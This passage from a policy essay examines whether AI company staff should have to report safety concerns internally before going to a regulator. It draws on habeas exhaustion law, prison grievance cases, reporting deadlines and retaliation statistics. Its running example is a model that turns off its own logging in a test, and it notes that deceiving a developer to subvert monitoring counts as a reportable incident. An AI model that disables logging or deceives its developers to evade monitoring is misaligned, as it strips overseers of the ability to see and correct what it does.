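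Who receives the report may matter most. The Right to Warn proposal, EU law and, where a regulator exists, UK law all let staff tell an authority immediately and set extra conditions only for telling the public. A legislature needs stronger reasons to make staff wait before telling a regulator than before telling the public, since a regulator can keep the matter secret.

An internal step also has to protect the people who use it. SB 53's anonymous process is open to a covered employee with a good-faith belief, but the statute protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee with a good-faith belief but not reasonable cause could use the process correctly, be identified anyway and have no claim under that part of the law, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. A legislature would have to remove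 this mismatch before making such a process compulsory.

### A fault found two weeks before launch

Suppose the evaluator finds the logging fault and reports it internally on day 0, and the company plans to release the model on day 14. The table compares the release date with existing deadlines. Only the SEC's deadline requires a person to wait. The others set how soon a company must answer staff, inform its directors or tell the state about an incident. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

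| Event | Time allowed | Latest day | Before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tells an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (SB 53) | 24 hours from discovery | 1 | Yes |
| Company reports a safety incident (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | 3 | Yes |
| OpenAI acknowledges a misconduct report | 2 business days, as a target | 2 to 4 | Yes |
| Company reports any other critical safety incident (SB 53) | 15 days from discovery | 15 | No |
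| OpenAI gives an update on a misconduct report | 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | 30 | No |
| Company updates a person who used its anonymous process (SB 53) | Monthly | About 30 | No |
| Company shares the report with its directors (SB 53) | Quarterly | About 90 | No |
| Organisation gives feedback on an internal report (EU Directive) | Three months from an acknowledgement due within seven days | About 98 | No |
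| Compliance or audit employee can qualify for an award (SEC) | 120 days | 120 | No |
| OpenAI finishes reviewing a safety concern | No deadline | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the three shortest deadlines are certain to pass before the launch, and they may not help the evaluator. OpenAI's two-day target for acknowledging reports covers misconduct, and an acknowledgement only confirms that her report has arrived. Under the policy, OpenAI promises to tell her when the review of a safety concern has ended. The two rapid duties to inform the state apply only if her finding counts as an incident.

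SB 53 does not require companies to tell the state about a catastrophic danger as such, and LawAI notes that most of the incidents they must report involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. If the logging fault qualified and the company discovered it on day 0, it could ship on day 14, report to the state on day 15 and still meet the deadline.

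The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, also begin with an incident, though they look shorter. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A model that has only turned off its logging in a test has probably not caused any such incident.

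Finding the fault earlier would not change the results much. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, with a model before release. Even if the evaluator found the fault on the first morning, OpenAI's 30-day update and SB 53's monthly update could arrive two days after launch.

A better rule would set the deadline for the internal step by counting back from the launch. If an authority needs five days to examine a report, a 14-day gap leaves at most nine days for the internal step. If the authority takes seven days just to acknowledge reports, as the Directive allows, she would have to write by day seven to get a reply before the launch. If it needs two weeks or more, there is no time for an internal wait, so she should tell the authority and the company at the same time. When the launch is months away, a fixed limit of perhaps 30 days would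 stop the company from using all that time.

The company could get more time by postponing the launch and confirming the new date in writing. The launch has to pause along with the evaluator's clock. Habeas law pauses a prisoner's one-year limit while a state petition is pending, but pausing only the evaluator's clock would harm her, because the launch date would keep getting closer.

All this assumes that an authority could act before day 14, which is doubtful in California. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The evaluator's managers may be the only people who definitely have the power to postpone the launch, so she should normally tell them promptly under any rule. Her report to the state may still be useful after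 the launch if the company hosts the model and can withdraw it, but it would be much less useful if the company had released the weights for anyone to download.

### Objections from both sides

Exceptions lead to lawsuits because somebody has to decide whether they apply. The SEC first proposed letting compliance staff seek awards if their company failed to disclose a violation within "a reasonable time" or acted in bad faith. Lawyers for whistleblowers objected that people would not risk their careers on such vague terms. Business groups objected that staff would decide for themselves when a reasonable time had passed and would disrupt internal investigations. Many commenters feared that companies would have to disclose every allegation, however weak. Some law firms wanted compliance staff to be required to use internal procedures without exception.

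Other commenters proposed fixed periods, including one of 75 days and a range of 90 to 180. The SEC's choice of 120 days settled what counts as a reasonable time, but its other two exceptions still depend on what a person had a "reasonable basis to believe". A fixed date can't replace that test, because nobody knows in advance when a manager will start deleting files. But a legislature can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by not making the employee's legal protection depend on guessing correctly.

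Companies can fairly object that nine days is too short for a proper investigation. An engineer might repeat the logging test in an afternoon but need weeks to learn whether the cause is the model, the test software or the interaction between them. Under a short deadline, some faults would reach an authority before they were fully understood, and some of those would turn out to be harmless. But to decide whether to ship on day 14, the company only needs to know whether the fault is real and whether another safeguard contains it.

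The internal investigation can also continue after the waiting period ends. The SEC has said that companies often contact its staff early in an internal investigation, and that the staff may agree to wait for the results before deciding what to do. An AI authority could do the same if its staff could judge whether a company's reasons for delay were genuine.

Supporters of free choice object that a fixed wait gives a dishonest manager time to hide the evidence, and this objection is harder to answer. The SEC said its 120 days were not a "grace period" and warned that it would consider how promptly companies reported themselves when deciding whether to be lenient. That warning may influence a company that expects to be caught. The exception for obstruction doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator may not learn that someone has deleted her logs until she looks for them.

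A sealed report could help. On day 0, the evaluator would send her account and a secure copy of the logs to the authority, which would open them when the waiting period ended or she claimed an exception. The company would have a chance to repair the fault, and she would have proof of what she knew and when. But the authority would need secure storage, and the company would have to trust it with unreleased test results. Some companies might prefer that she talk to the regulator on day 0 instead.

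The internal step would often be very short. If evaluators get the 20 business days that the Code recommends, they will find many of the faults in the last month before a release, and some in the last few days. A fault found the day before launch leaves no time to wait. Opponents can reasonably ask whether a step that lasts only a few days benefits companies enough to justify the disputes over who should have taken it.

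## Whether a company's safety channel resembles a state court

A prisoner sent back to state court by a federal judge goes before another judge, who keeps a public record and has sworn to uphold the Constitution. But if the evaluator reports the logging fault through her company's safety channel, her report goes to people who work for the company. Supporters of an internal-first rule think the company should still get the first chance to respond, while opponents think this lets the company judge a complaint against itself. It helps to consider why courts require exhaustion and whether those reasons also apply to a company's safety channel.

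### Why federal judges wait for state courts

The main reasons for the exhaustion rule appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rose v. Lundy* (1982). A Tennessee jury had convicted Noah Lundy of rape. He asked a federal court for habeas corpus on four grounds but had properly taken only two to the state courts. The district judge thought the violations too entangled to separate. He read the trial transcript, found ten instances of prosecutorial misconduct, and granted the writ. Lundy had raised only five of those instances in the state courts. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice O'Connor wrote that a federal judge must dismiss a petition that mixes exhausted and unexhausted claims. The prisoner can then take the unexhausted claims to the state courts or drop them.

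O'Connor relied mainly on comity between state and federal courts. She quoted *Ex parte Royall*, in which the justices wanted to avoid needless conflict between "courts equally bound to guard and protect rights secured by the Constitution". She also thought that state courts should have the first chance to correct their own errors and would become more familiar with federal claims by hearing more of them. Finally, a claim that has been through the state courts usually reaches the federal judge with a complete factual record.

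Yackle, in *The Exhaustion Doctrine in Federal Habeas Corpus* (1983), traces comity to the law of nations, where one country's courts hold back to avoid interfering with another's. Some judges had also defended exhaustion because it saves federal judges work, or because state judges know local procedure best. Yackle found these reasons less persuasive. He thought exhaustion should control only the timing of federal review, and he criticised judges for turning a flexible practice into rigid rules.

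### The same reasons applied to a company

An AI company has no claim to comity. State courts receive it because they belong to a separate government and their judges have the same duty as federal judges to protect constitutional rights. The company is a private business whose managers have to weigh safety against revenue and a launch date, so a regulator who opens an investigation immediately isn't overruling an equal.

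A company's lawyer could reply that California has left much of the work to companies, since SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Courts do make people use a government agency's procedures first, partly out of respect for the responsibility Congress gave the agency. But writing the framework doesn't make the company the judge of whether it has followed the framework.

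Even state courts can misuse the chance to hear a claim first. In the 1940s, Illinois prisoners who challenged their convictions kept learning that they had chosen the wrong procedure. One, Jack Young, said his guilty plea was involuntary. The state's attorney conceded that he deserved a hearing, yet no Illinois procedure seemed to provide one. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to give the Illinois courts another chance. Yackle's *The Misadventures of State Postconviction Remedies* calls that decision "dead wrong" and argues that prisoners shouldn't have to use state postconviction remedies at all, because they too often frustrate federal rights. If that criticism is fair to courts, which have independent judges, a company's safety channel probably deserves no more deference.

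The chance to correct errors is a better reason for reporting internally first, and in one way it is stronger for a company than for a court. A state court that finds an error may order a new trial, which takes months, while an engineer might repair the logging in a day. But the company would be judging a complaint against itself. The state also both prosecutes a prisoner and rules on his claim, but its prosecutor and judge hold separate offices, the judge normally gives reasons in public, and the prisoner can appeal. The evaluator's report may go to someone who answers to the executive who set the launch date, and the company need not publish its reasons. She should therefore tell the company so that it can repair the fault, but if the company concludes that nothing is wrong, a regulator has no reason to defer to that conclusion.

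The company can also produce a useful record. An internal report may lead managers to save the test logs, keep a copy of the model as it was that day and write down who knew what. If an executive replies that a second monitor catches the behaviour, the regulator has a specific statement to check. However, the company creates this record about itself and controls access to it. Federal judges normally presume that a state court's findings of fact are correct, but a regulator should not presume the same of a compliance team's memo. The need for a record supports a duty to preserve evidence more directly than a waiting period, because a company can start saving logs on the day of the report whether or not the evaluator has also contacted the state.

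### Other people's risk

The comparison also fails because a prisoner seeks relief for a wrong done to him, while the evaluator reports a danger to other people. If the prisoner has to spend two more years in the state courts, he suffers most of the harm from the delay, and if he misses a deadline, he loses his own claim. If a model that turns off its logging puts the hospital's patients at risk, they remain exposed during a wait that they never agreed to and probably don't know about.

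This makes procedural default especially hard to defend. Patients would go without a warning because an engineer they have never met filled in the wrong form, which is much harder to justify than making a prisoner accept the consequences of his lawyer's mistake, as the *Coleman* majority did.

The evaluator is also more likely than a prisoner to give up, because she can drop the matter, keep her salary and hope that somebody else notices. A prisoner who gives up may stay in prison for decades, so he has a strong reason to persist through every stage. A procedure that would only annoy a determined prisoner could therefore lead the evaluator to stop pursuing her concern.

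### When the first forum is inadequate

Prison grievance systems resemble a company's channel more closely than state courts do, because a prison, like a company, handles complaints about its own conduct. In *McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered such a system at a time when Congress had set no exhaustion rule for federal prisoners. John McCarthy, a prisoner at Leavenworth in Kansas, said that staff had ignored his medical needs after a back operation. He wanted only money, which the grievance system couldn't award. He had 15 days to file a formal complaint and faced further deadlines for two appeals.

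The justices held that he could go straight to court. They weighed his interest in prompt access to a judge against the prison system's interest in handling complaints itself, and they found that its procedure didn't even produce a formal record that a court could rely on. They also described three situations in which people generally shouldn't have to exhaust a remedy:

- Waiting would harm the person's case, for example because the agency has no reasonable time limit or because the injury would be irreparable.
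- The agency may have no power to grant effective relief. In an earlier case, students who wanted to integrate a public school didn't have to complain first to a superintendent who couldn't order any correction himself.
- The people deciding are biased or have already made up their minds.

All three could apply to the evaluator. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, and a launch in two weeks might cause irreversible harm. A compliance team may have no authority to postpone the launch, and the executives who have it may already have decided to go ahead. If the company had already dismissed two similar warnings, *McCarthy* would also be more favorable to her than the habeas rule on futility. She could argue that managers had prejudged the matter, but she would need evidence. A manager's financial interest in the launch would be relevant, but if that alone excused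 her, hardly anyone would have to report internally.

Judges created these exceptions, which they can do only where the legislature hasn't imposed a strict rule. Four years later, Congress imposed such a rule on prisoners.

### Ngo's late grievance

The Prison Litigation Reform Act (PLRA) of 1996 bars prisoners from suing over prison conditions until they have exhausted "such administrative remedies as are available". A 1980 statute had required state prisoners to exhaust a grievance system only if it was "plain, speedy, and effective", it met federal minimum standards, and a judge thought exhaustion appropriate. The PLRA removed all of those conditions.

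Viet Mike Ngo was serving a life sentence for murder in California. In 2000, officials put him in segregation over alleged misconduct in the prison chapel. They returned him to the general population two months later but, he said, barred him from various religious activities. He filed a grievance about six months after that. The prison rejected it because California gave prisoners 15 working days to file. He then sued.

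In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Ngo, a prisoner. Justice Alito's majority opinion required "proper exhaustion", meaning that a prisoner must use every step of the grievance system and follow its rules, including its deadlines. Otherwise, Alito argued, a prisoner who didn't want to use the system could file late on purpose, wait for the rejection and go to court. He also thought that prompt grievances would help courts, because officials could question witnesses while their memories were fresh.

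Justice Stevens answered in dissent that the PLRA governs when prisoners may sue and contains no penalty for procedural mistakes. He argued that such a penalty bars good and bad claims alike, and may affect good ones more, because people who repeatedly file frivolous complaints learn the rules. He gave the example of a woman who is raped by a guard and misses the deadline because she correctly fears retaliation. Stevens would have let judges dismiss suits by prisoners who deliberately bypassed the grievance system, but not suits by those who made an honest mistake or were afraid.

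Prisoners generally had no more than 15 days to file a grievance, and in nine states they had between two and five days, according to surveys of state rules that the dissent took from briefs by the American Civil Liberties Union and a Yale legal clinic. Most states let officials accept late grievances but didn't require them to. Prisoners also made mistakes unrelated to deadlines. One prison dismissed a prisoner's appeal about a delay in copying documents because he had written to the head of the corrections department instead of the official in charge of grievance appeals.

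Alito reasonably worried that prisoners would deliberately bypass the grievance system, and an employee who dislikes her manager might do the same with a safety channel. But a rule whose only penalty is delay would still give the company a chance to respond first. Alito's confidence in prisons is harder to extend to companies. He thought it speculative that prisons would design rules to trap people, because officials who want order need a system that prisoners trust. A company also wants its staff to trust it, but if a missed step defeats an employee's retaliation claim, a confusing procedure saves the company money.

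### Three ways a remedy can be unavailable

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ross v. Blake* (2016) shows how an honest person can use the wrong channel. Shaidon Blake, a Maryland prisoner, said that a guard named Michael Ross held him while another guard punched him repeatedly in the face. Blake told a senior officer the same day. The prison system's internal investigators spent a year on the case and condemned the guard who had thrown the punches, and a jury later awarded Blake $50,000 against that guard. Blake had thought the investigation took the place of a formal grievance, but Ross argued that the suit against him was barred because Blake had never filed one with the warden.

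A federal appeals court excused this as a reasonable mistake. The justices rejected that excuse because Congress had made exhaustion mandatory. But they sent the case back, because a prisoner only has to use remedies that are "available", and Maryland's may not have been. Wardens there routinely dismissed grievances while the investigators were working on the same incident, and some seem to have had a rubber stamp for these dismissals.

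Justice Kagan described three ways a remedy that exists on paper can be unavailable in practice. The examples from an AI company are hypothetical.

| Why the remedy is unavailable | In a prison | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| It is a dead end | The office named in the handbook says it can't consider grievances, or officials never grant any relief | The compliance team accepts safety concerns but has no power to act on them and never passes them to anyone who has |
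| Nobody can understand it | No ordinary prisoner can work out what the rules require | The policy demands a form that staff can't find, and nobody can say who accepts it |
| Officials obstruct it | They trick, mislead or threaten a prisoner so that he doesn't use it | A manager says that an email to him is enough, and the company later insists that only the form counted |

This test is better than the *Carrier* test for a channel that the accused organisation runs, because it depends on how the channel works in practice. It is still too strict for AI staff. A slow process counts as available if it can provide some relief, even after the launch. If the rules have two reasonable readings, the prisoner must follow the one that requires more of him. An employee could easily make Blake's mistake by discussing a fault with the security team and assuming that this counted as a report.

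Courts also disagree about intimidation. John Boston's *Ross v. Blake* (2016), a short guide to the decision, notes that some courts ask whether the threat would deter a person of ordinary firmness, while others apply a subjective test. The choice of test could matter to an engineer whose visa depends on his job, because he might give in to a veiled threat that a colleague with permanent residence would ignore.

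### Who decides whether someone tore up the forms

Kyle Richards, a prisoner in Michigan, alleged that a prison employee named Thomas Perttu had sexually abused him and other prisoners. Richards said that when he tried to file grievances, Perttu destroyed them and threatened to kill him if he filed more. Perttu denied the allegations and asked the court to dismiss the case because Richards hadn't exhausted the grievance process. He supplied a statement from the prison's grievance coordinator that the records contained no such grievances. The records would look the same if Perttu had destroyed the grievances, so the statement proves very little.

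A magistrate judge held a hearing by video, where Richards represented himself and questioned several witnesses who said they had seen Perttu destroy the forms. The judge didn't believe them, and the district court dismissed the case. In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury should have decided the dispute over exhaustion. Richards was also suing over the destruction of his grievances and the threats, so the judge's ruling on exhaustion had settled the main facts of a claim on which he had a right to a jury. The Court didn't decide whether Richards was telling the truth. Chief Justice Roberts noted that prisoners can rarely start again after such a dismissal, because the deadlines for grievances have long passed. Justice Barrett, in dissent, thought the majority had read a right to a jury into a statute that doesn't mention one.

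The same overlap would arise if the evaluator said that a manager had deleted her report and then dismissed her for writing it. The company would argue that she had never used the internal channel, and the same evidence would bear on whether she had used it and why she was dismissed. The company shouldn't make that decision, and the decision shouldn't be based on its records alone. *Perttu* concerns juries in federal court, so it wouldn't settle how a state agency should handle such a dispute. But it is a good reason to give her a full hearing before her case can be rejected for lack of an internal report, and it strengthens the argument for letting her send the authority a sealed copy.

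### What happened to prisoners' lawsuits

If exhaustion improves internal channels, prisoners should need to sue less often, and they did sue much less after 1996. According to figures Stevens took from the prison officials' brief for his dissent, prisoners filed 41,679 civil rights suits in federal court in 1995 and 25,504 in 2000, a fall of 39 percent. The prison population was growing, so the rate fell faster, from 37 suits per 1,000 inmates to 19, and it was about 16 by 2004.

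JD Supra's *Twenty Years After Reform* gives a rate of around 25 lawsuits per 1,000 prisoners in 1996 and about 10 two decades later. One set of figures is probably lower than the other because it also counts people in local jails, who sue less often. In both sets, the rate fell by more than half.

Stevens thought the penalty for procedural mistakes was unnecessary because the drop in prisoner suits came before 2002, when a federal appeals court first read such a penalty into the PLRA. The majority replied that he was confusing correlation with causation. A prisoner who hasn't exhausted his remedies can still file a suit, and it appears in the statistics even if a judge dismisses it the next month. The majority attributed more of the drop to other parts of the PLRA, which made judges screen complaints early and stopped frequent filers from avoiding court fees.

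Both arguments have some force. The timing suggests that filings could fall a long way without a strict default rule. But it can't show that the milder exhaustion rule caused the fall, because Congress made other changes at the same time. *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (Schlanger, 2014) lists higher filing fees and lower fees for prisoners' lawyers alongside exhaustion, and describes the grievance procedures as "error-inviting". Any of these could have discouraged prisoners from suing.

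The results also varied greatly between states. In Prison Legal News's reprint of Schlanger's article, Iowa had the highest rate in 1995, at 101.7 federal suits per 1,000 people in its jails and prisons. By 2012 its rate had fallen 88 percent, to 12.5. The same federal statute applied in every state, so local conditions must have mattered too. A state with an unusually high rate also had more room to decline.

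Prisoners were not suing unusually often when Congress passed the PLRA in 1996. Prison Policy Initiative's *20 years is enough* (2016), which argues for repealing the Act, uses Schlanger's data to show that the rate was lower that year than from 1979 to 1988. The total number of suits had grown because the country was imprisoning more people. Piehl and Schlanger, in *Determinants of Civil Rights Filings in Federal District Court*, used panel data, which follow the same places over time, to relate filings to jail and prison populations before and after the Act. That design accounts for population growth better than comparing two years does, but isolating the effect of exhaustion would still be hard because Congress introduced the PLRA's other restrictions at the same time.

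The larger problem is that a count of lawsuits can't show why people didn't sue. The number falls both when a prison fixes its heating after a grievance and when a guard tears up the form. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how many grievances prisoners filed, how many succeeded, and how many of the suits judges dismissed as unexhausted had merit.

California's first figures on reports from AI staff, due in 2027, will have the same problem. A low number could mean that companies fix faults quickly or that employees are afraid to report them. An internal-first rule would make the figures harder to interpret, because the state would never count the concerns that people dropped after talking to a manager. A legislature that wanted such a rule should at least require companies to tell the state how many internal reports they received, how long each took and what they changed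 as a result.

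## What happens to people who report internally first

Before the evaluator emails her manager about the logging, she would like to know how likely the company is to fix the problem and how likely it is to punish her for reporting it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from other industries. Much of it also comes from lawsuits, awards and famous scandals, so it leaves out people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

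### Whether companies act on internal reports

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of nearly two million internal hotline reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies (Stubben and Welch, 2020, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*). Companies that received more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and face fewer serious lawsuits.

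The two professors' earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company and a busy one. The busier company had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9 and 20.4 percent. The professors found no evidence that heavier use was associated with more reports to regulators.

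These are correlations, though their direction is surprising, since more misconduct should lead to both more internal reports and more lawsuits. But the companies with more internal reports also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed, and they may have faced fewer lawsuits for those reasons.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that the data came from NAVEX Global, a company that sells hotlines. AIWI notes that Anthropic also uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, so the tool applies to AI too. The outcomes measured, fines and lawsuits, apply less well, because people sue over harassment and accounting fraud when somebody has already lost something. The logging fault has hurt nobody yet, and a company could ignore it for a year without being sued. Fines and lawsuits also don't show what happened to the employees who wrote the reports.

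Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found much worse outcomes. They studied the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered. Their sample included 897 employees who had reported internally before suing. In 60 percent of cases, the employees said the company had ignored them, and in 10 percent that it had tried to cover up the problem. Companies opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases.

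However, an employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to sue. Suppose 1,000 people report internally, and their companies fix 900 of the problems. The other 100 people sue, and six say the company investigated. A researcher who read only the lawsuits would find an investigation rate of 6 percent, even though companies had fixed 90 percent of the problems. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see complaints that stayed inside the company. Their results are therefore compatible with Stubben and Welch's.

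The employees in these lawsuits mostly reported to a direct supervisor (38 percent) or top management (34 percent), and rarely to a hotline (2 to 4 percent). Hotline reports may be rare in lawsuits because hotlines resolve most of what they receive, or because they don't work. Dey and colleagues cite a study by Eugene Soltes in which a fifth of 250 firms had obstacles to reporting, such as a wrong phone number or a dead website. An AI company could check for such obstacles by sending a test report to its own hotline every month.

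A reporting channel that works technically can still do harm if the company doesn't act on the reports. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that a company that claims zero tolerance but doesn't enforce it might make matters worse. The AI equivalent would be a company that invites safety concerns and then launches on schedule regardless of what staff report.

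### What reporting cost employees

Only a fifth of the 897 employees described no retaliation. Companies fired 37 percent, harassed 16 percent, threatened 10 percent and demoted 6 percent, and another 7 percent quit. These figures come from the employees' own court filings, and people suing a former employer have a reason to describe its conduct harshly.

Public records suggest milder long-term effects. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. They estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood. By that rough measure, whistleblowers earned up to 8.6 percent less, or about $6,500 less a year. The researchers could trace the careers of 89 whistleblowers on a networking site. Of these, 52 percent found a next job at least as good as the old one, after an average gap of about a year.

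An AI engineer might lose more than this, because much of her pay may be in shares that she forfeits if the company dismisses her. She also has less to gain, because SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, while the False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect about $140,000 on average from their lawsuits.

The same data help test the fear that rewards draw employees away from internal channels. Dey and colleagues looked at three appeals court decisions that made these lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country. Courts there received 6.9 percent more lawsuits, but the share of employees who had reported internally first did not fall. This is evidence against the prediction that corporate law firms made about the SEC's rewards in 2011. It also suggests that New York City's proposed incentives would not necessarily stop AI company employees from reporting internally first. However,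 the False Claims Act covers fraud against the government, and the city's programme would cover something quite different.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowing cases to learn what would help AI whistleblowers in particular. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, relying mostly on interviews and press reports.

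Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally. By their last report, at least 83 percent had reported externally. Organisations retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers and unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

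Beri and Baker acknowledge this sample's limits. It contains only 30 cases, all successful and well known. Internal reports in such a sample will almost always be followed by external ones, because problems that a company quietly fixes don't become famous whistleblower cases. The sample is also too small to compare people who reported internally first with those who reported externally first. If organisations had retaliated against 11 of the 15 who began internally and 8 of the 15 who began externally, the difference could easily be due to chance.

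People who report internally and get nowhere often go outside. This finding applies best to the evaluator's case, and a company that ignores her shouldn't assume that the matter has ended. The findings on timing apply poorly because she has two weeks, while ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years.

### Workplace surveys

Surveys also cover people who never sued or became famous. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's global survey, *GBES 2023* (2023), 46 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation for it. The Institute of Business Ethics (2024) surveyed more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries. Among its 753 British respondents, 63 percent of those who knew of misconduct had raised concerns, and 29 percent of those who raised concerns said they had faced retaliation or some other personal disadvantage, according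 to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*.

Other surveys cover retaliation that people witnessed as well as retaliation they suffered. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16 percent of employees had experienced or seen retaliation, compared with four in ten board members. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that 54 percent of people in the same survey who had used a whistleblowing channel said they had been pressured not to.

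Many employees who know of unethical behaviour at work tell nobody. Gallup surveyed 21,543 US employees in May 2024, and 23 percent had seen or had first-hand knowledge of such behaviour in the past year. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, a Gallup analysis by Wetherell and Pendell, puts the share who report it at 40 percent. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions*, which draws on 1.2 million responses at 98 companies, puts it at half. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, two-thirds reported what they knew. Respondents' main reasons for silence were fear for their jobs and doubt that the organisation would act, each at 34 percent, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*.

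The survey results differ because the questions and respondents differ, and "retaliation" can mean anything from a manager's coldness to dismissal. Much of the misconduct is bullying or harassment, so reporting it means accusing a particular person, who may want revenge. The evaluator isn't accusing anyone, which should make her finding safer to report, but it threatens a launch her colleagues have worked towards for months.

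The SEC decided not to require internal reporting first, partly because it expected that some people would then tell nobody. These surveys show that silence is already common, but they don't measure how many of the silent employees would speak to a regulator instead.

### Tracing the 75 and 95 percent

Advocates for AI whistleblowers often cite two figures together. In December 2025, AIWI wrote that insiders had first reported internally in 75 percent of successful SEC cases in 2021, and that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Together, the figures suggest that internal reporting is the much more dangerous choice.

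The SEC rewarded 108 people in 2021, about 60 percent of them current or former insiders of the organisation they reported, according to its *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress*. More than 75 percent of those insiders had raised their concerns internally "or understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew of the violations", so some of them may have told nobody at the company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* estimates that roughly 16 of about 65 insiders fell into neither group. In earlier years, more than 80 percent of insiders had addressed the matter internally.

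The 95 percent figure probably comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, and not from the SEC, which by late 2021 had brought only four enforcement actions over retaliation, far too few to produce such a figure. The paper covers court decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts. In 102 decisions, the record showed clearly how the employee had reported. Of these employees, 91 percent alleged retaliation for reporting only internally, 5 percent for reporting only to the government, and 4 percent for doing both. In 19 of the cases the court found illegal retaliation, and 18 of those 19 employees, or 95 percent, had reported only internally.

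The 91 percent is evidently the "over 90%" that AIWI cited a month later, this time crediting Kohn and his co-authors. Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so he has an interest in the result. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which conclusions the count supports.

The share of retaliation victims who started internally isn't enough to compare risk. The comparison also requires the share of all reporters who start internally. Suppose 1,000 employees report something and their employers retaliate against 100 of them, 95 of whom started internally. If 750 of the 1,000 started internally, 12.7 percent of that group suffered retaliation, compared with 2 percent (five people) of the other 250. The rate was about 6.3 times as high for those who started internally.

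Now suppose 970 started internally and the retaliation counts stayed the same. The 95 cases are then 9.8 percent of the internal group, and the other five are 16.7 percent of the remaining 30. In this example, starting internally was safer, with about 0.6 times the risk of retaliation.

| Share of all reporters who start internally | Where a share like this appears | Risk of starting internally, compared with externally |
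|---|---|---|
| 50% | Beri and Baker's 30 cases | 19 times |
| 75% | Insiders who received SEC awards in 2021 | 6.3 times |
| 95% | The break-even point | Equal |
| 97% | Close to a general poll of employees | 0.6 times |

The last row may be the most realistic for ordinary workplaces. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* describes a poll of 4,600 employees in which only 2 percent went outside the company to report misconduct they had observed. Some of that 2 percent had presumably reported internally first, so the share who started externally would be even smaller.

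None of these shares can be compared directly with the 95 percent, because they describe different people. The award recipients all eventually went to the SEC, and their information led to a successful case. The 19 employees had won a finding of retaliation in court, and 18 of them had not gone to the government at all. Someone who reported internally, saw the problem fixed and kept her job appears in neither group. Nineteen is also a small sample. If one of the 18 had started with the government, the share would fall to 89 percent, and the ratio in the 75 percent row would drop to about 2.8.

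Kohn and his co-authors may well be right that a confidential report to a regulator is safer, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it never learns about. But their count can't show how much safer it is, or whether it stays safer once the regulator starts asking questions that only three people could have prompted.

Retaliation rates among people who chose to report internally may also understate the danger of internal channels. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the False Claims Act study, found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. If employees already avoid the worst internal channels, those who do report internally are at comparatively low risk. An internal-first rule would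 require the others to report internally too, and they would probably face retaliation at a higher rate than any measured among volunteers.

### Formal dissent in nuclear power and aviation

Some safety-critical fields have special procedures for staff who disagree with their employer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", a written objection to an agency position. A panel reviews it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats and appeal the outcome. The commission's staff also have civil service protection, and the agency has no product to launch, conditions that would be harder for an AI company to copy than the panel.

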